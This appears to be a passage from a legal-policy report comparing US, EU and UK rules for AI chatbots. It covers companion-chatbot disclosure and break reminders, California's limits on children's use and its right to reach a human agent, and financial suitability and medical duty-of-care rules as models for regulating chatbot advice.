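Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025), the operator of an AI companion must notify users that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must give this notice at the beginning of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The law took effect on 5 November 2025 and applies to all users, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. California's timed reminders apply only to users whom the operator knows to be minors.

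Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, compares the California statute with the newer laws in Oregon and Washington. Together with New York's law, they require the following notices:

| Law | All users | Minors | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 1702 | At the start, at most once a day, then every three hours | Same as for adults | 5 November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | If a reasonable person would be misled | Every three hours, with a reminder to take a break, if the operator knows the user is a minor | 1 January 2026 |
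| Washington, HB 2225 | At the start, then every three hours | At the start, then every hour, if the operator knows the user is a minor or the chatbot is directed to minors | 1 January 2027 |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | If a reasonable person would believe the chatbot was human | Every three hours, with a reminder to take a break, if the operator knows or has reason to believe the user is a minor | 1 January 2027 |

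When a three-hour reminder is due depends on what counts as a break in the conversation. Gluck notes that California does not define "continuing" interactions or specify how long a pause must be to reset the clock. For example, a 15-year-old might chat from 6 pm to 8.30 pm, stop for dinner, and chat again from 9.15 pm to 11.30 pm. If dinner resets the clock, the operator does not have to give a reminder that evening. If the clock stops during dinner and then resumes, the reminder is due at 9.45 pm. If it keeps running, the reminder is due as soon as the user returns. A statute could remove the doubt by requiring operators to add up all use in a day, or by stating that a pause of, say, 30 minutes ends a session.

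The start of an interaction can be just as uncertain. Under New York's daily maximum, a user who opens the app ten times in a day has to be shown only one opening notice. Washington's law has no such maximum, so the number of notices depends on whether each visit counts as a new interaction. An earlier draft, the Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225*, expressly required notice in every new session. It also required a disclaimer whenever a user sought medical advice, which would have covered the patient who asked about stopping a medicine. As Gluck describes them, the enacted law's disclosure rules contain neither requirement.

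The different rules for minors are also difficult to apply because the operator must know or guess a user's age to tell which interval applies. Oregon's standard probably requires operators to act on signs of age in the conversation, such as a mention of homework, while California's requires actual knowledge. Gluck expects some operators to show hourly notices to everyone.

### Time limits for children

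California's SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, goes further than reminders by limiting how long a child can use a companion chatbot. The bill-tracking site GovBuddy has the full text (*SB 1119*, 2026). The main duties begin on 1 July 2027 and cover everyone under 18. Operators must either determine users' ages by methods California law specifies or apply most of the protections to all users.

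By default, a child may spend no more than one hour in a continuous session and two hours a day with an operator's companion chatbots. The operator must also turn off push notifications and the chatbots' memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent whose account is linked to the child's can change these settings. Notices that the chatbot is an AI must recur "periodically during extended interactions", in language suited to a child, but the statute does not set an interval.

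An operator can enforce the limits with a timer, and its server logs will show whether the timer worked. But children can still easily avoid the limits. The daily limit covers only one operator's chatbots, so a child who has used up two hours can switch to another company's app. The statute also doesn't specify how long a child must stay away before starting a second one-hour session. If a few minutes are enough, the session limit requires just a short break, and only the daily limit restricts total use.

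SB 1119 also deletes the part of SB 243 that, since January 2026, has required an operator that knows a user is a minor to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, give the three-hour reminders, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. The bill sets no delayed date for the deletion, and California statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the year after enactment. The replacement duties start six months after that.

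The wording of the two statutes therefore appears to leave a gap from 1 January to 30 June 2027. During those months, the provisions would not require operators to give a 14-year-old timed reminders, and would require them to disclose that the chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person would be misled. SB 243's crisis protocol and its warning about suitability for minors would remain, as would other laws on sexual material involving children. Nothing in SB 1119 suggests that legislators wanted this gap. Drafters usually avoid one by having the repeal take effect on the same date as the duties that replace it, and the legislature could still do this through urgent legislation.

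### Whether notices and reminders work

A company can comply with a notice requirement without changing what its users believe or do. The effect of a notice seems to depend heavily on what the user is doing.

Telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot can greatly reduce purchases. In a field experiment reported in *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), more than 6,200 customers of a financial company received sales calls from either human workers or a voice chatbot. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as well as proficient workers and about four times as well as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation reduced purchases by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

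That result supports a notice at the start of a sales conversation, since customers cared whether they were dealing with a machine. It doesn't show that the notice led to better decisions. Some customers may have refused a useful loan because they disliked the caller. The experiment is also several years old, and people who now talk to chatbots daily may react less strongly.

Labels had no such effect on political persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone believed their label, but the labels made no significant difference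 to how much participants changed their minds or how accurate they thought the message was.

Disclosure can make emotional support less effective. *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) reports that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than replies written by humans, but that people felt less heard once they learned a reply came from an AI. This suggests that a reminder may take away some of the comfort a user opened the app to find, though it doesn't justify deceiving people.

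Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) develop this concern in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*. They argue that most people who seek out a companion chatbot already know it isn't human and can become attached to it anyway. Some confide in it because no human is listening. For a person with few friends, repeated reminders that their one source of support is not a person could deepen the loneliness. They base this argument on related research and did not test the reminders that New York requires. The three experiments did not test such reminders either, because they examined disclosure or labelling rather than a notice repeated every few hours.

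The evidence is therefore much stronger for a single notice at the start than for repeated ones. The wording of the repeated notices is also questionable. In the chat logs described earlier, one user kept pasting in a text meant to preserve a chatbot's "personality". A notice that the chatbot was "not human" would not have contradicted the belief that it was a machine with a self. SB 1119 addresses that belief more directly by requiring reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from telling a child that it is sentient, conscious or capable of emotion.

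California and Oregon combine the reminder that the chatbot is artificial with a suggestion to take a break. A legislator worried about lonely users could require only the suggestion, which is meant to interrupt a habit rather than correct a belief about the chatbot. The evidence for limiting use is incomplete. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial with 981 participants, found that people who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign people to different amounts of use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse.

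### When a customer asks for a person

California's AB 1609, signed on 28 September 2026, gives customers a way to reach a person, which a notice that they are talking to a machine does not provide. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue that provide goods and services to customers. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), these businesses may not represent a customer service chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled.

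During regular business hours, customers must also be able to request a human agent through a simple feature, such as a menu choice or a commonly understood command. Once a customer asks, the business must make a "good faith effort" to do one of two things:

- connect the customer to an agent within 15 minutes, or
- offer a specific appointment within one business day.

Once the consumer is connected, the business must make the same effort to keep any single wait under 15 minutes and total waiting time under an hour. The duty doesn't cover requests made by email, web form or voicemail.

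The first version was stricter. The office of the bill's author, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), announced in January 2026 that the bill would require a live representative within five minutes. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) objected that fixed times don't allow for routine swings in demand, which are one of the main reasons businesses use chatbots. This is a fair point about call centres, because an airline with enough agents to answer everyone within five minutes during a snowstorm would have most of them idle in an ordinary week. The later version addresses the problem with the longer period, the option of an appointment, and exceptions for emergencies, outages and other unforeseen circumstances.

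CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, led a coalition of business groups that criticized the good-faith standard, questioning how the attorney general could measure or audit good faith. Under the enacted law, "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed and intended to achieve compliance are sufficient. For waiting times, a business's duty is therefore mostly to run a reasonable system, rather than to meet a standard in each conversation. Even if a log showed that a customer asked for an agent at 2.03 pm and was still waiting at 2.40 pm, the business could defend itself with a sensible staffing plan.

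The requirement to provide the request feature has no such qualification. If a chatbot repeatedly answers "let me speak to a person" with a list of help articles, the transcript is strong evidence of a breach, regardless of the staffing plan. This requirement is probably the more useful half of the law for a customer who can't get past the chatbot.

AB 1609 does not cover many conversations in which access to a person would be valuable. It exempts hospitals' communications about care, so the patient asking about a medicine could not rely on it. It also excludes services with a free option and a paid upgrade, which seems to describe many consumer chatbots. Only public prosecutors can enforce it, with penalties of up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. Because the duty applies only when a customer asks for a person, it helps only those who realise they need to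 ask. Jake Moffatt, for example, had no reason to ask Air Canada for a human agent, because the chatbot's answer about bereavement fares seemed clear.

The European Union gives a similar right to consumers who buy financial services at a distance, such as online loans. Under Directive 2023/2673, whose rules apply from 19 June 2026, a trader that uses online tools such as chatbots must let the consumer request and obtain human intervention before the contract is made, and in justified cases afterwards. As under AB 1609, the consumer has to ask, but the directive sets no revenue threshold and no deadline in minutes. The right is best suited to the period before the consumer signs, when talking to a person can still prevent a mistake.

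The same directive requires the trader to explain the proposed contract well enough for consumers to assess for themselves whether it fits their needs and financial situation. A borrower who reaches a human agent and receives a clear explanation can still choose an unsuitable loan, and the right to human intervention does not by itself require the agent to advise against it.

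## Duties borrowed from financial advice

Before recommending an investment, a firm must learn enough about the client to have good grounds for believing that the investment fits the client's circumstances. Explaining the investment clearly does not satisfy this requirement, which lawyers call suitability. Suitability is the most developed model for a duty to question a chatbot's users, because it applies to one recommendation made to one person.

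### When the duty arises and what the adviser must ask

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokers in the United States. Under FINRA's *2111. Suitability*, a broker must understand an investment well enough to have a reasonable basis for believing that it suits at least some investors. A broker who recommends a bond without understanding its risks breaks the rule even if the bond suits the customer. The broker must also reasonably believe that the bond suits that customer.

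A series of trades must not be excessive as a whole, even if each one looked suitable. Signs of excess include how quickly the account's holdings turn over and how much the account must earn to cover its costs. For example, a $10,000 account that pays $1,500 a year in charges has to earn 15% a year before the customer gains anything. A regulator who read one conversation at a time would miss the excess.

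The broker must make reasonable efforts to learn the customer's age, other investments, financial situation, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk. The broker may leave out a factor only with a documented, specific reason to think it irrelevant. A disclaimer cannot remove these responsibilities.

Since June 2020, Rule 2111 has not applied to recommendations covered by Regulation Best Interest, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that protects people investing for themselves or their households. Under the eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, the obligation arises "when making a recommendation". The regulation keeps the three suitability tests and also bars brokers from putting their own interests ahead of the customer's. Before or at the time of the recommendation, brokers must also disclose in writing fees, conflicts of interest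 and any important limits on what they may recommend.

A broker's compliance with the regulation depends on their conduct at the time of the recommendation, regardless of whether the share price later falls or rises. This differs from negligence, where a claimant must prove a loss.

Regulation Best Interest also imposes system-level duties. The firm must write and enforce policies on compliance and conflicts of interest, and must end sales contests that reward staff for selling particular securities within a limited period. Investment advisers, whom US law regulates separately from brokers, owe a broader duty. According to an SEC staff bulletin, their fiduciary duty covers the whole relationship with a client, whereas Regulation Best Interest applies only when a broker makes a recommendation.

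The European Union's main investment law, MiFID II, has a similar duty in Article 25, which the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) publishes in its online rulebook. A firm giving investment advice must find out about the client's:

- knowledge and experience of that type of investment,
- financial situation, including ability to bear losses, and
- objectives, including tolerance for risk.

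Before the transaction, the firm must give the client a statement that sets out the advice and explains how it meets the client's preferences, objectives and other characteristics. When the client buys by telephone, for example, the firm may send the statement immediately afterwards, but only if the client agreed to this and had the option of delaying the purchase to receive it first.

*Assessment of suitability and appropriateness* sets out the detailed rules, in a version the UK retained after leaving the EU. Where relevant, the firm must ask about regular income, assets and financial commitments. If it does not get the necessary information, it must not recommend anything. It may rely on the client's answers unless it knows, or ought to know, that they are manifestly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete. The rules also cover automated advice, and a firm's responsibility "shall not be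 reduced by the use of an electronic system".

The duty is much lighter when the firm gives no advice. For most other services, Article 25 requires the firm only to ask about the client's knowledge and experience, and to warn the client if the investment seems inappropriate. The firm can skip these questions if the client orders ordinary listed shares on their own initiative and the firm has explained that it will not check whether the shares are appropriate. Somebody can therefore buy a share through an app without being asked about their debts, although an adviser would have to ask about them before recommending the same share.

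### Personal advice and general information

The leading American case on the difference between advice and publishing is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe had a criminal record, and the SEC had revoked his company's registration as an investment adviser. He kept publishing newsletters with investment advice for paying subscribers. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's official report, the SEC sued, and an appeals court found that the Investment Advisers Act did not distinguish person-to-person advice from impersonal advice in publications.

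The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the newsletters fell within the Act's exclusion for genuine publications, so Lowe did not need to register to publish them. The majority understood the Act as regulating people who give advice tailored to a client's concerns, whereas Lowe sent every subscriber the same text. Three other justices agreed that Lowe should win, but on free-speech grounds.

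A chatbot can switch from writing for a general audience to writing for one reader within a minute. If a user asks for a summary of a bank's annual results, the reply resembles an item in a newsletter. If the user then asks, "Should I buy the shares, given what I owe?", the chatbot writes an answer for that user.

European law states the boundary more precisely. Under the definition in *Article 9 of the Commission Regulation* (2018), which UK legislation reproduces, a recommendation is personal if it is made to someone as an investor or potential investor, or as an investor's agent. The adviser must either present it as suitable for that person or base it on the person's circumstances. ESMA's *Supervisory briefing on understanding the definition of advice under MiFID II* (2023) turns the law into five questions, all of which must be answered yes before a service counts as investment advice:

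1. Is there a recommendation, explicit or implied?
2. Does it concern a transaction in a particular financial instrument, such as one company's shares?
3. Does the firm present it as suitable, or base it on the person's circumstances?
4. Does the firm issue it other than exclusively to the public?
5. Is the recipient an investor or potential investor, or an agent for one?

Under this test, advice to prefer bonds to shares is generic, because it does not concern a particular investment. If a firm that gives this advice then names a fund, its earlier generic remarks become part of the advice. A website that lists funds matching criteria chosen by the client is probably not giving advice, but a firm may be giving advice if it highlights one of them with "people like you tend to buy this product". Advising someone not to buy can also be investment advice.

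FINRA's rule in the United States similarly excludes general information about diversification, inflation or the past returns of different kinds of investment, provided that the broker does not recommend a particular security. However, FINRA does not define "recommendation" and decides on the facts of each case whether a broker has made one, so a company designing a chatbot would find ESMA's questions easier to turn into tests.

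### Where a general-purpose chatbot falls

Suppose a user tells a chatbot her age, debts and goals, and later asks about shares in a named supermarket chain. If the chatbot says, "Yes, they would suit you", its answer meets all five of ESMA's tests. A disclaimer that this is "not financial advice" would be unlikely to change that. It also would not matter that the user paid nothing.

A chatbot's reply may count as personal advice even if the operator has the chatbot ignore what the user said earlier. Under ESMA's briefing, a recommendation is treated as based on the client's circumstances if the client could reasonably expect the firm to be using the information. Someone who gave a bank her details for a mortgage cannot reasonably expect its online share-dealing service to use them when she places an order herself. But a user who mentioned her debts in the same chat, or who has switched on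 the chatbot's memory, has good reason to expect the chatbot to take them into account. A memory feature therefore makes a reply more likely to count as personal advice.

In its March 2026 report on the limits of its powers, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services in the UK, stated that people who use general-purpose chatbots for financial decisions "aren't receiving regulated advice", because these tools are not set up for that purpose. But the FCA thinks a language model deployed specifically to give financial advice probably does need authorisation.

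In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, a trade-press article from August 2026, Fatchett argues that this conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny", while accepting that there are real legal complications. The wording of the definition of a personal recommendation favours Fatchett, because it depends on what was communicated and to whom, whereas the FCA looks mainly at what the product is for. ESMA's briefing also warns that calling a service non-advised is not enough to make it so. The FCA may still be right, because a company normally needs authorisation only if it gives advice on a professional basis, and a court might hesitate to attribute every sentence from a general-purpose chatbot to the company that runs it.

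In the United States, whether a chatbot's financial recommendation creates a legal duty depends first on who operates the chatbot. Regulation Best Interest applies only to brokers, dealers and people associated with them. If a broker's app includes a chatbot that recommends a share, the broker must act in the customer's best interest. A general-purpose service that gives the same answer has no duty under that regulation, however much it knows about the user. It might still need to register as an investment adviser, and *Lowe* would offer it little protection for replies tailored to one user's debts.

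A legislator who wanted the same duty to apply to both services would have to make it depend on the reply instead of the company's licence. For example, the duty could begin when a service advises for or against a named investment and knows the user's circumstances or has been asked to consider them.

### An example: £20,000 in savings and £6,000 of card debt

A user in the UK has £20,000 in savings, owes £6,000 on a credit card at 24% interest and has set nothing aside for emergencies. He asks whether to buy shares in one company. Under a suitability duty, the service would need to ask more before it could recommend them:

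| Question | Answer that would normally stop a recommendation to buy |
|---|---|
| How much do you want to invest in this company? | Most of the £20,000 |
| What do you earn, is it regular, and what must you spend each month? | Income is uncertain or barely covers the bills |
| Do you have other debts, and will you pay off the card first? | He will keep paying 24% interest |
| When will you need the money? | Within a few years, perhaps for a deposit on a flat |
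| What other investments do you have? | None, or mostly shares in the same industry |
| Have you bought shares before, and do you know that these could become worthless? | He does not understand the risk |
| What would you do if they lost half their value? | He would have to borrow to pay the rent |

If a user declines to give the information the service needs, the service may not make a recommendation. It also has to deal with contradictory answers. If a user says he can afford to lose the money but would have to borrow if the shares fell, the service should ask again.

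The facts he volunteered are already a strong argument against buying. Interest on the card costs about £1,440 a year. Paying off the £6,000 balance would save that for certain, so the shares would have to return more than 24% a year after costs and tax to be a better use of the money. Repayment would leave him £14,000. If his essential spending is £2,000 a month, a reserve of three to six months would take £6,000 to £12,000 of that, leaving £2,000 to £8,000 to invest.

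The size of the purchase also matters. If he wants only one £50 share, he can bear the loss. But putting that £50 toward his card debt would save him £12 a year in interest, so a firm would struggle to explain why buying the share was in his interest.

Suppose he answers that he has a steady salary, wants to invest £10,000, has never owned shares and hopes to buy a flat in three years. A licensed service could then comply with a reply like this:

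> We recommend not buying these shares now. Your card debt costs you about £1,440 a year, and you have no emergency fund. Paying off the card and keeping £8,000 for emergencies would leave you £6,000. You want to buy a flat in three years, and one company's shares could lose much of their value by then, so we suggest keeping that money in savings too. If your plans change, we can look at this again.

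The firm would also have to send him the reply in a form he could keep. Advice not to buy can be investment advice, so the firm would need the same information for this reply as for a recommendation to buy. It may also need a separate permission for the part about the card, since the UK regulates advice on paying off debts.

An unlicensed chatbot would have to be more careful. It could explain what 24% interest costs, why people keep an emergency reserve, and how one company's shares differ from a diversified fund, but it could not say whether he should buy. This is a drawback of the boundary between advice and information, because the direct answer would probably help him most.

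A regulator could check compliance with parts of this duty quite easily. A transcript would show whether the service recommended the shares without asking when the user needed his money. The regulator would find it harder to judge whether the recommendation was suitable, and two competent advisers might disagree about the remaining £6,000.

### How regulators treat automated advice and AI

Regulators have mostly applied existing rules to software. In 2017, SEC staff published guidance on robo-advisers, which recommend or manage portfolios using clients' answers to an online questionnaire. The staff were concerned that a questionnaire might collect too little information or leave contradictory answers unresolved. A chatbot could do better because it can ask follow-up questions, but it could also omit a question that a fixed form would always include.

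The SEC proposed going further in 2023, with rules on conflicts of interest created by predictive technology, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025. FINRA told brokers in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology, and added a section on generative AI to its oversight report for 2026. ESMA said in 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them.

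The UK has discussed general-purpose chatbots most directly. In April 2026, a minister and the FCA's chief executive agreed to work together on how AI affects the limits of regulation, according to an HM Treasury meeting note (2026). In July, the FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), led by its executive director Sheldon Mills. The review recommended that the FCA consider within three to six months whether regulation should extend to general-purpose models, as reported in Scottish Financial News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers*.

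The FCA has so far preferred voluntary action. In October it urged AI providers to make the limits of chatbots' financial guidance clearer and said it would include six of the review's recommendations in its existing work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Three days later, its head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said the FCA would not advocate legislative change, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

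This approach relies on consumers understanding which services are regulated, and many don't. In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 44% mistakenly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% that they would be compensated if AI advice went wrong. Although 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information, 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on its output. A clearer notice might correct the mistakes about regulation and compensation, but it would do less for people who are willing to rely on chatbots despite knowing that they make mistakes.

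Some of those mistakes concern simple facts. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot told users that they could put £25,000 into an ISA, a tax-free UK savings or investment account, although the annual limit is £20,000. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* cites this result from a report in *The Guardian*. The result is weak evidence of how often current chatbots get such questions wrong, because it concerns one question and companies update their models frequently. But a service could ask suitability questions about the user's debts, income and goals and still get the ISA limit wrong, so it also needs the kind of product knowledge that FINRA's reasonable-basis test requires.

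### The advice gap

The main objection to suitability rules is that they make advice too expensive for people with modest savings. Suppose interviewing a client, assessing the answers and writing the report takes five hours, at £200 an hour. The £1,000 bill would be 5% of the savings of the user with the card debt, but 0.2% of a £500,000 portfolio. Advisers therefore have good reason to prefer wealthy clients.

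FCA figures suggest that about 9% of UK adults took regulated financial advice in the year to May 2024. Around seven million adults had at least £10,000 in cash savings and might have been missing out on the benefits of investing. Not all of them need an adviser, and some are right to keep their money in cash. But a rule that protects people who receive advice does not help people who cannot afford it, and may lead them to use an unregulated chatbot.

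The FCA's answer is targeted support, which began in April 2026. It lets firms make suggestions designed for groups of consumers with common characteristics, without giving each person what the FCA calls "individual, often expensive, regulated advice". The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes it as "group-based" guidance. These suggestions are close to the "people like you" message that ESMA's briefing gives as an example of an implied recommendation, which helps explain why the UK needed legislation to allow them under lighter rules.

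For example, a firm might define a group of people who have more than £10,000 in cash, an emergency reserve, no expensive debts and no plans to spend the money within five years. It could suggest a diversified fund to everyone in the group. The user with the card debt would not belong to it, but the firm would need to ask about debts to find that out. Targeted support reduces the number of questions, but the firm must still ask enough to keep people out of the wrong group.

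The EU is also reducing what advisers must ask. According to CMS, another law firm, advisers will no longer have to assess a client's knowledge and experience when recommending diversified, simple and cost-efficient products, but they will still have to consider the client's needs, objectives and financial situation. Linklaters reported in June 2026 that the reform had not yet been formally adopted and that most of the changes would apply only from around the second quarter of 2029.

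The cost objection is weaker for chatbots than for human advisers. Most of the £1,000 in the example pays for an adviser's time, and a chatbot can ask seven questions and write a report for very little. But Greg Davies of the consultancy Oxford Risk doubts that "a plausible-sounding chatbot" will close the advice gap. He argues in International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* that AI improves outcomes only if it is built around a genuine understanding of the client, and that firms will need suitability logic that others can audit.

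Automating advice also does not remove the cost of being responsible for it. A licensed firm has to test its service, handle complaints and compensate clients when its advice is wrong, and one faulty question could affect thousands of clients. A legislator could keep these costs down by requiring only a few questions about debts, emergency savings and when the user needs the money, and only before the chatbot recommends a particular investment. A user could then ask how shares work without first answering questions about their finances.

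## Duties borrowed from medical consultation and licensed advice

The law requires doctors to take reasonable care when they advise patients, and it bars people without a licence from practising medicine. A legislator could apply either rule to chatbots. Under a duty of care, a chatbot would have to take reasonable care when answering a dizzy patient who wants to stop a medicine. A licensing rule would determine whether it may answer that patient at all.

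### When one consultation creates a duty

A broker's suitability duty begins with a recommendation, but a doctor's duty usually begins with a relationship that both doctor and patient have accepted, even if neither says so. According to *The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit*, an informal discussion by telephone or in a social setting may be enough. In one example, *Adams v. Via Christi*, a doctor gave telephone advice to a woman whose daughter, a former patient, had abdominal pain early in pregnancy. The daughter died of a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, and the doctor was liable despite having neither examined nor spoken to her.

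Whether a doctor-patient relationship exists depends largely on what the doctor did. *Three Cases of Emergency Department Medical Malpractice Involving “Consultations”* explains that courts look for an "affirmative act" on the patient's behalf, such as taking part in diagnosis or treatment. A hospital doctor who came to a bedside, read the chart and realised that the patient belonged with another service had not performed such an act. The patient's expectations also matter. *A Question of Duty* notes that a doctor who receives an email from a stranger can avoid a relationship by not replying, or by telling the sender to see their own doctor. But a relationship can form if a caller reasonably believes that a doctor has agreed to treat the present illness, and so stops looking for help elsewhere.

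Operators of general-purpose chatbots could decline to answer users, but their chatbots reply to almost everyone. Under the affirmative-act test, a chatbot that explains what blood pressure is has not acted for a particular patient, but one that reads a user's test results and suggests a diagnosis has done something that would create a duty if a doctor did it.

The Minnesota Supreme Court went further in *Warren v. Dinter* (2019) and did not require a physician-patient relationship for malpractice liability. A nurse practitioner wanted to admit her patient, Susan Warren, to hospital. Policy & Medicine's *Minnesota Supreme Court Expands Medical Malpractice Liability Outside of Physician-Patient Relationship* reports that the hospital group randomly assigned the nurse practitioner's call to Richard Dinter, a doctor who looked after inpatients. He allegedly refused the admission after a short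 conversation, and the nurse practitioner stopped seeking one. Warren died of an untreated staph infection, and her son sued.

The trial court dismissed the claim because the call was "in the nature of an informal conversation between medical colleagues", and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that a doctor acting in a professional capacity owes a duty to someone who will foreseeably rely on the doctor's acts and suffer harm if the doctor is careless. The court did not decide whether Dinter had been careless. According to the opinion in the Caselaw Access Project, the defence's expert thought Warren would probably have died even in hospital, so her son still had to prove causation.

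Two judges dissented, and Miller (2020) argues in *Torts* that the test is too broad and could end "curbside consultations", in which doctors informally ask colleagues for advice. The worry is reasonable, but Dinter's call was more than an informal request for advice because he controlled whether the hospital would admit the patient. Most American states still require a doctor-patient relationship.

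*Warren* weakens a chatbot operator's likely defence that its terms of use deny any doctor-patient relationship, because the operator could still foresee that users will act on the chatbot's answers. But the decision concerns doctors acting as doctors, so a court would have to extend it to cover a software company. The problem that Wills raised about negligence also applies, since the operator's staff may not know that the user exists. A statute could avoid both problems by starting the duty when a user asks for advice about their own symptoms or treatment.

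### What a consultation requires

Once the duty exists, the doctor must do what a reasonably competent colleague would do. In an ordinary consultation that means asking about symptoms, illnesses and medicines, explaining the risks of treatment, referring the patient when necessary, arranging follow-up and keeping notes.

*Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) helped shape the law of informed consent, which requires doctors to explain the risks of treatment. In 1959 Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old with back pain, had an operation on his spine in Washington. His surgeon, William Spence, did not mention a risk of paralysis of about 1%, and Canterbury was partly paralysed soon afterwards. A federal appeals court held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find it significant, whatever other doctors customarily disclose.

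In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test and added to it. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, was expecting a large baby and had told her obstetrician that she was worried about the birth. The obstetrician did not tell her of a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. They did, and her son was born with severe disabilities. Under the court's test, doctors must also disclose a risk if they know, or should know, that the particular patient would care about it. They must describe reasonable alternatives too, and they can't meet the duty by overwhelming a patient with technical information.

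The duty to explain transfers well to chatbots, even though they perform no physical procedure for the user to consent to. Before discussing how to stop a medicine, a chatbot could explain the main risks of stopping and the alternatives, such as a lower dose or another drug. Under *Montgomery*, a long standard warning would not be enough for a user who has mentioned that she drives for a living. She should hear what a seizure caused by stopping would mean for her.

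The other parts of a consultation transfer less evenly:

| Part of the consultation | What a chatbot can do | What it can't do by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a history | Ask about symptoms, illnesses and other medicines | Examine the user or order a blood test |
| Explaining risks and alternatives | Describe them in plain words and answer questions | Tell reliably whether the user has understood |
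| Referral | Say whom to see and how urgently | Make sure that a professional takes over |
| Follow-up | Ask about an earlier symptom when the user returns | Notice that a user who stopped writing has fallen ill |
| Notes | Store the whole exchange | Add it to the file the user's doctor reads, unless the systems are connected |

The comparison with medicine is weakest on follow-up. A doctor who changes a dose can schedule another appointment two weeks later, but a chatbot can follow up only if the user returns and it has stored the earlier conversation. A duty to follow up could also conflict with laws meant to limit use. California's SB 1119, for example, will require memory and push notifications to be off by default for children.

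A legislator who copied the whole medical standard would require things that an operator can't deliver. Duties to take a history, give explanations and make referrals are more realistic, because a chatbot can do all three in the conversation and a transcript will show whether it did.

### The pharmacist's narrower duty

Pharmacists offer a more modest model. They advise people they have not examined, often in just a few minutes, about medicines someone else chose. American courts traditionally held that a pharmacist had to fill the prescription accurately, but that warning about side effects was the doctor's job because the doctor knew the patient's history and had weighed the risks. A pharmacist who recited every possible side effect might also frighten patients out of treatment they need.

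Many courts now distinguish these general warnings from warnings about a danger that the pharmacist knows a particular customer faces. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), a doctor prescribed the painkiller Toradol for Heidi Happel, who was allergic to aspirin and related drugs. The pharmacy had recorded her allergies but supplied the drug without a warning, and she had an allergic reaction. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy with this knowledge must warn either the patient or the doctor. This burden was small because a telephone call would have been enough.

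Other courts have added to the duty in particular situations. Indiana's supreme court held in *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994) that a pharmacist may have to stop refilling a prescription for a dangerous drug if the customer is using it up unreasonably fast. In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a pharmacy with no general duty to warn took one on by giving a customer what looked like a complete list of side effects. The list was short and left out a serious one.

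The rule in *Happel* would apply to a chatbot whose user mentions that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and half an hour later asks what to take for a headache. If the chatbot suggests ibuprofen without mentioning the risk of bleeding, the operator would be in breach, because the service already had the fact that made its answer dangerous. *Hooks* would apply when a user describes taking more and more of a sedative over several weeks, provided that the service stores earlier conversations. *Cottam* would apply when a chatbot offers to list "all the risks" but leaves out the most serious.

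This duty is easy to apply because it requires no diagnosis, and an inspector can search a transcript for the fact and then for the warning. But a duty based on the information a service holds gives the operator a reason to hold less, for instance by switching off memory and treating each session as new. The duty also doesn't protect a user who never mentions taking warfarin. Congress dealt with a similar gap in 1990. It required states to have pharmacists make a reasonable effort to collect the medical history of patients in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and offer to discuss their medicines. The patient may decline. A legislator could add the same light duty for chatbots by requiring the service to ask once about other medicines before it recommends one.

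The analogy has an important limit because a pharmacist checks a doctor's decision and can ring the doctor if something looks wrong, while many people consult a chatbot without any doctor involved. Some also ask it how to depart from what their doctor prescribed. In those conversations, the pharmacist's duty is too narrow unless the operator must also send the user back to the prescriber.

### New York's attempt to ban unlicensed answers

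The alternative is to forbid chatbots from giving professional advice. The sponsors of New York's bill S7263 tried this, and they narrowed the bill considerably as it went through the legislature.

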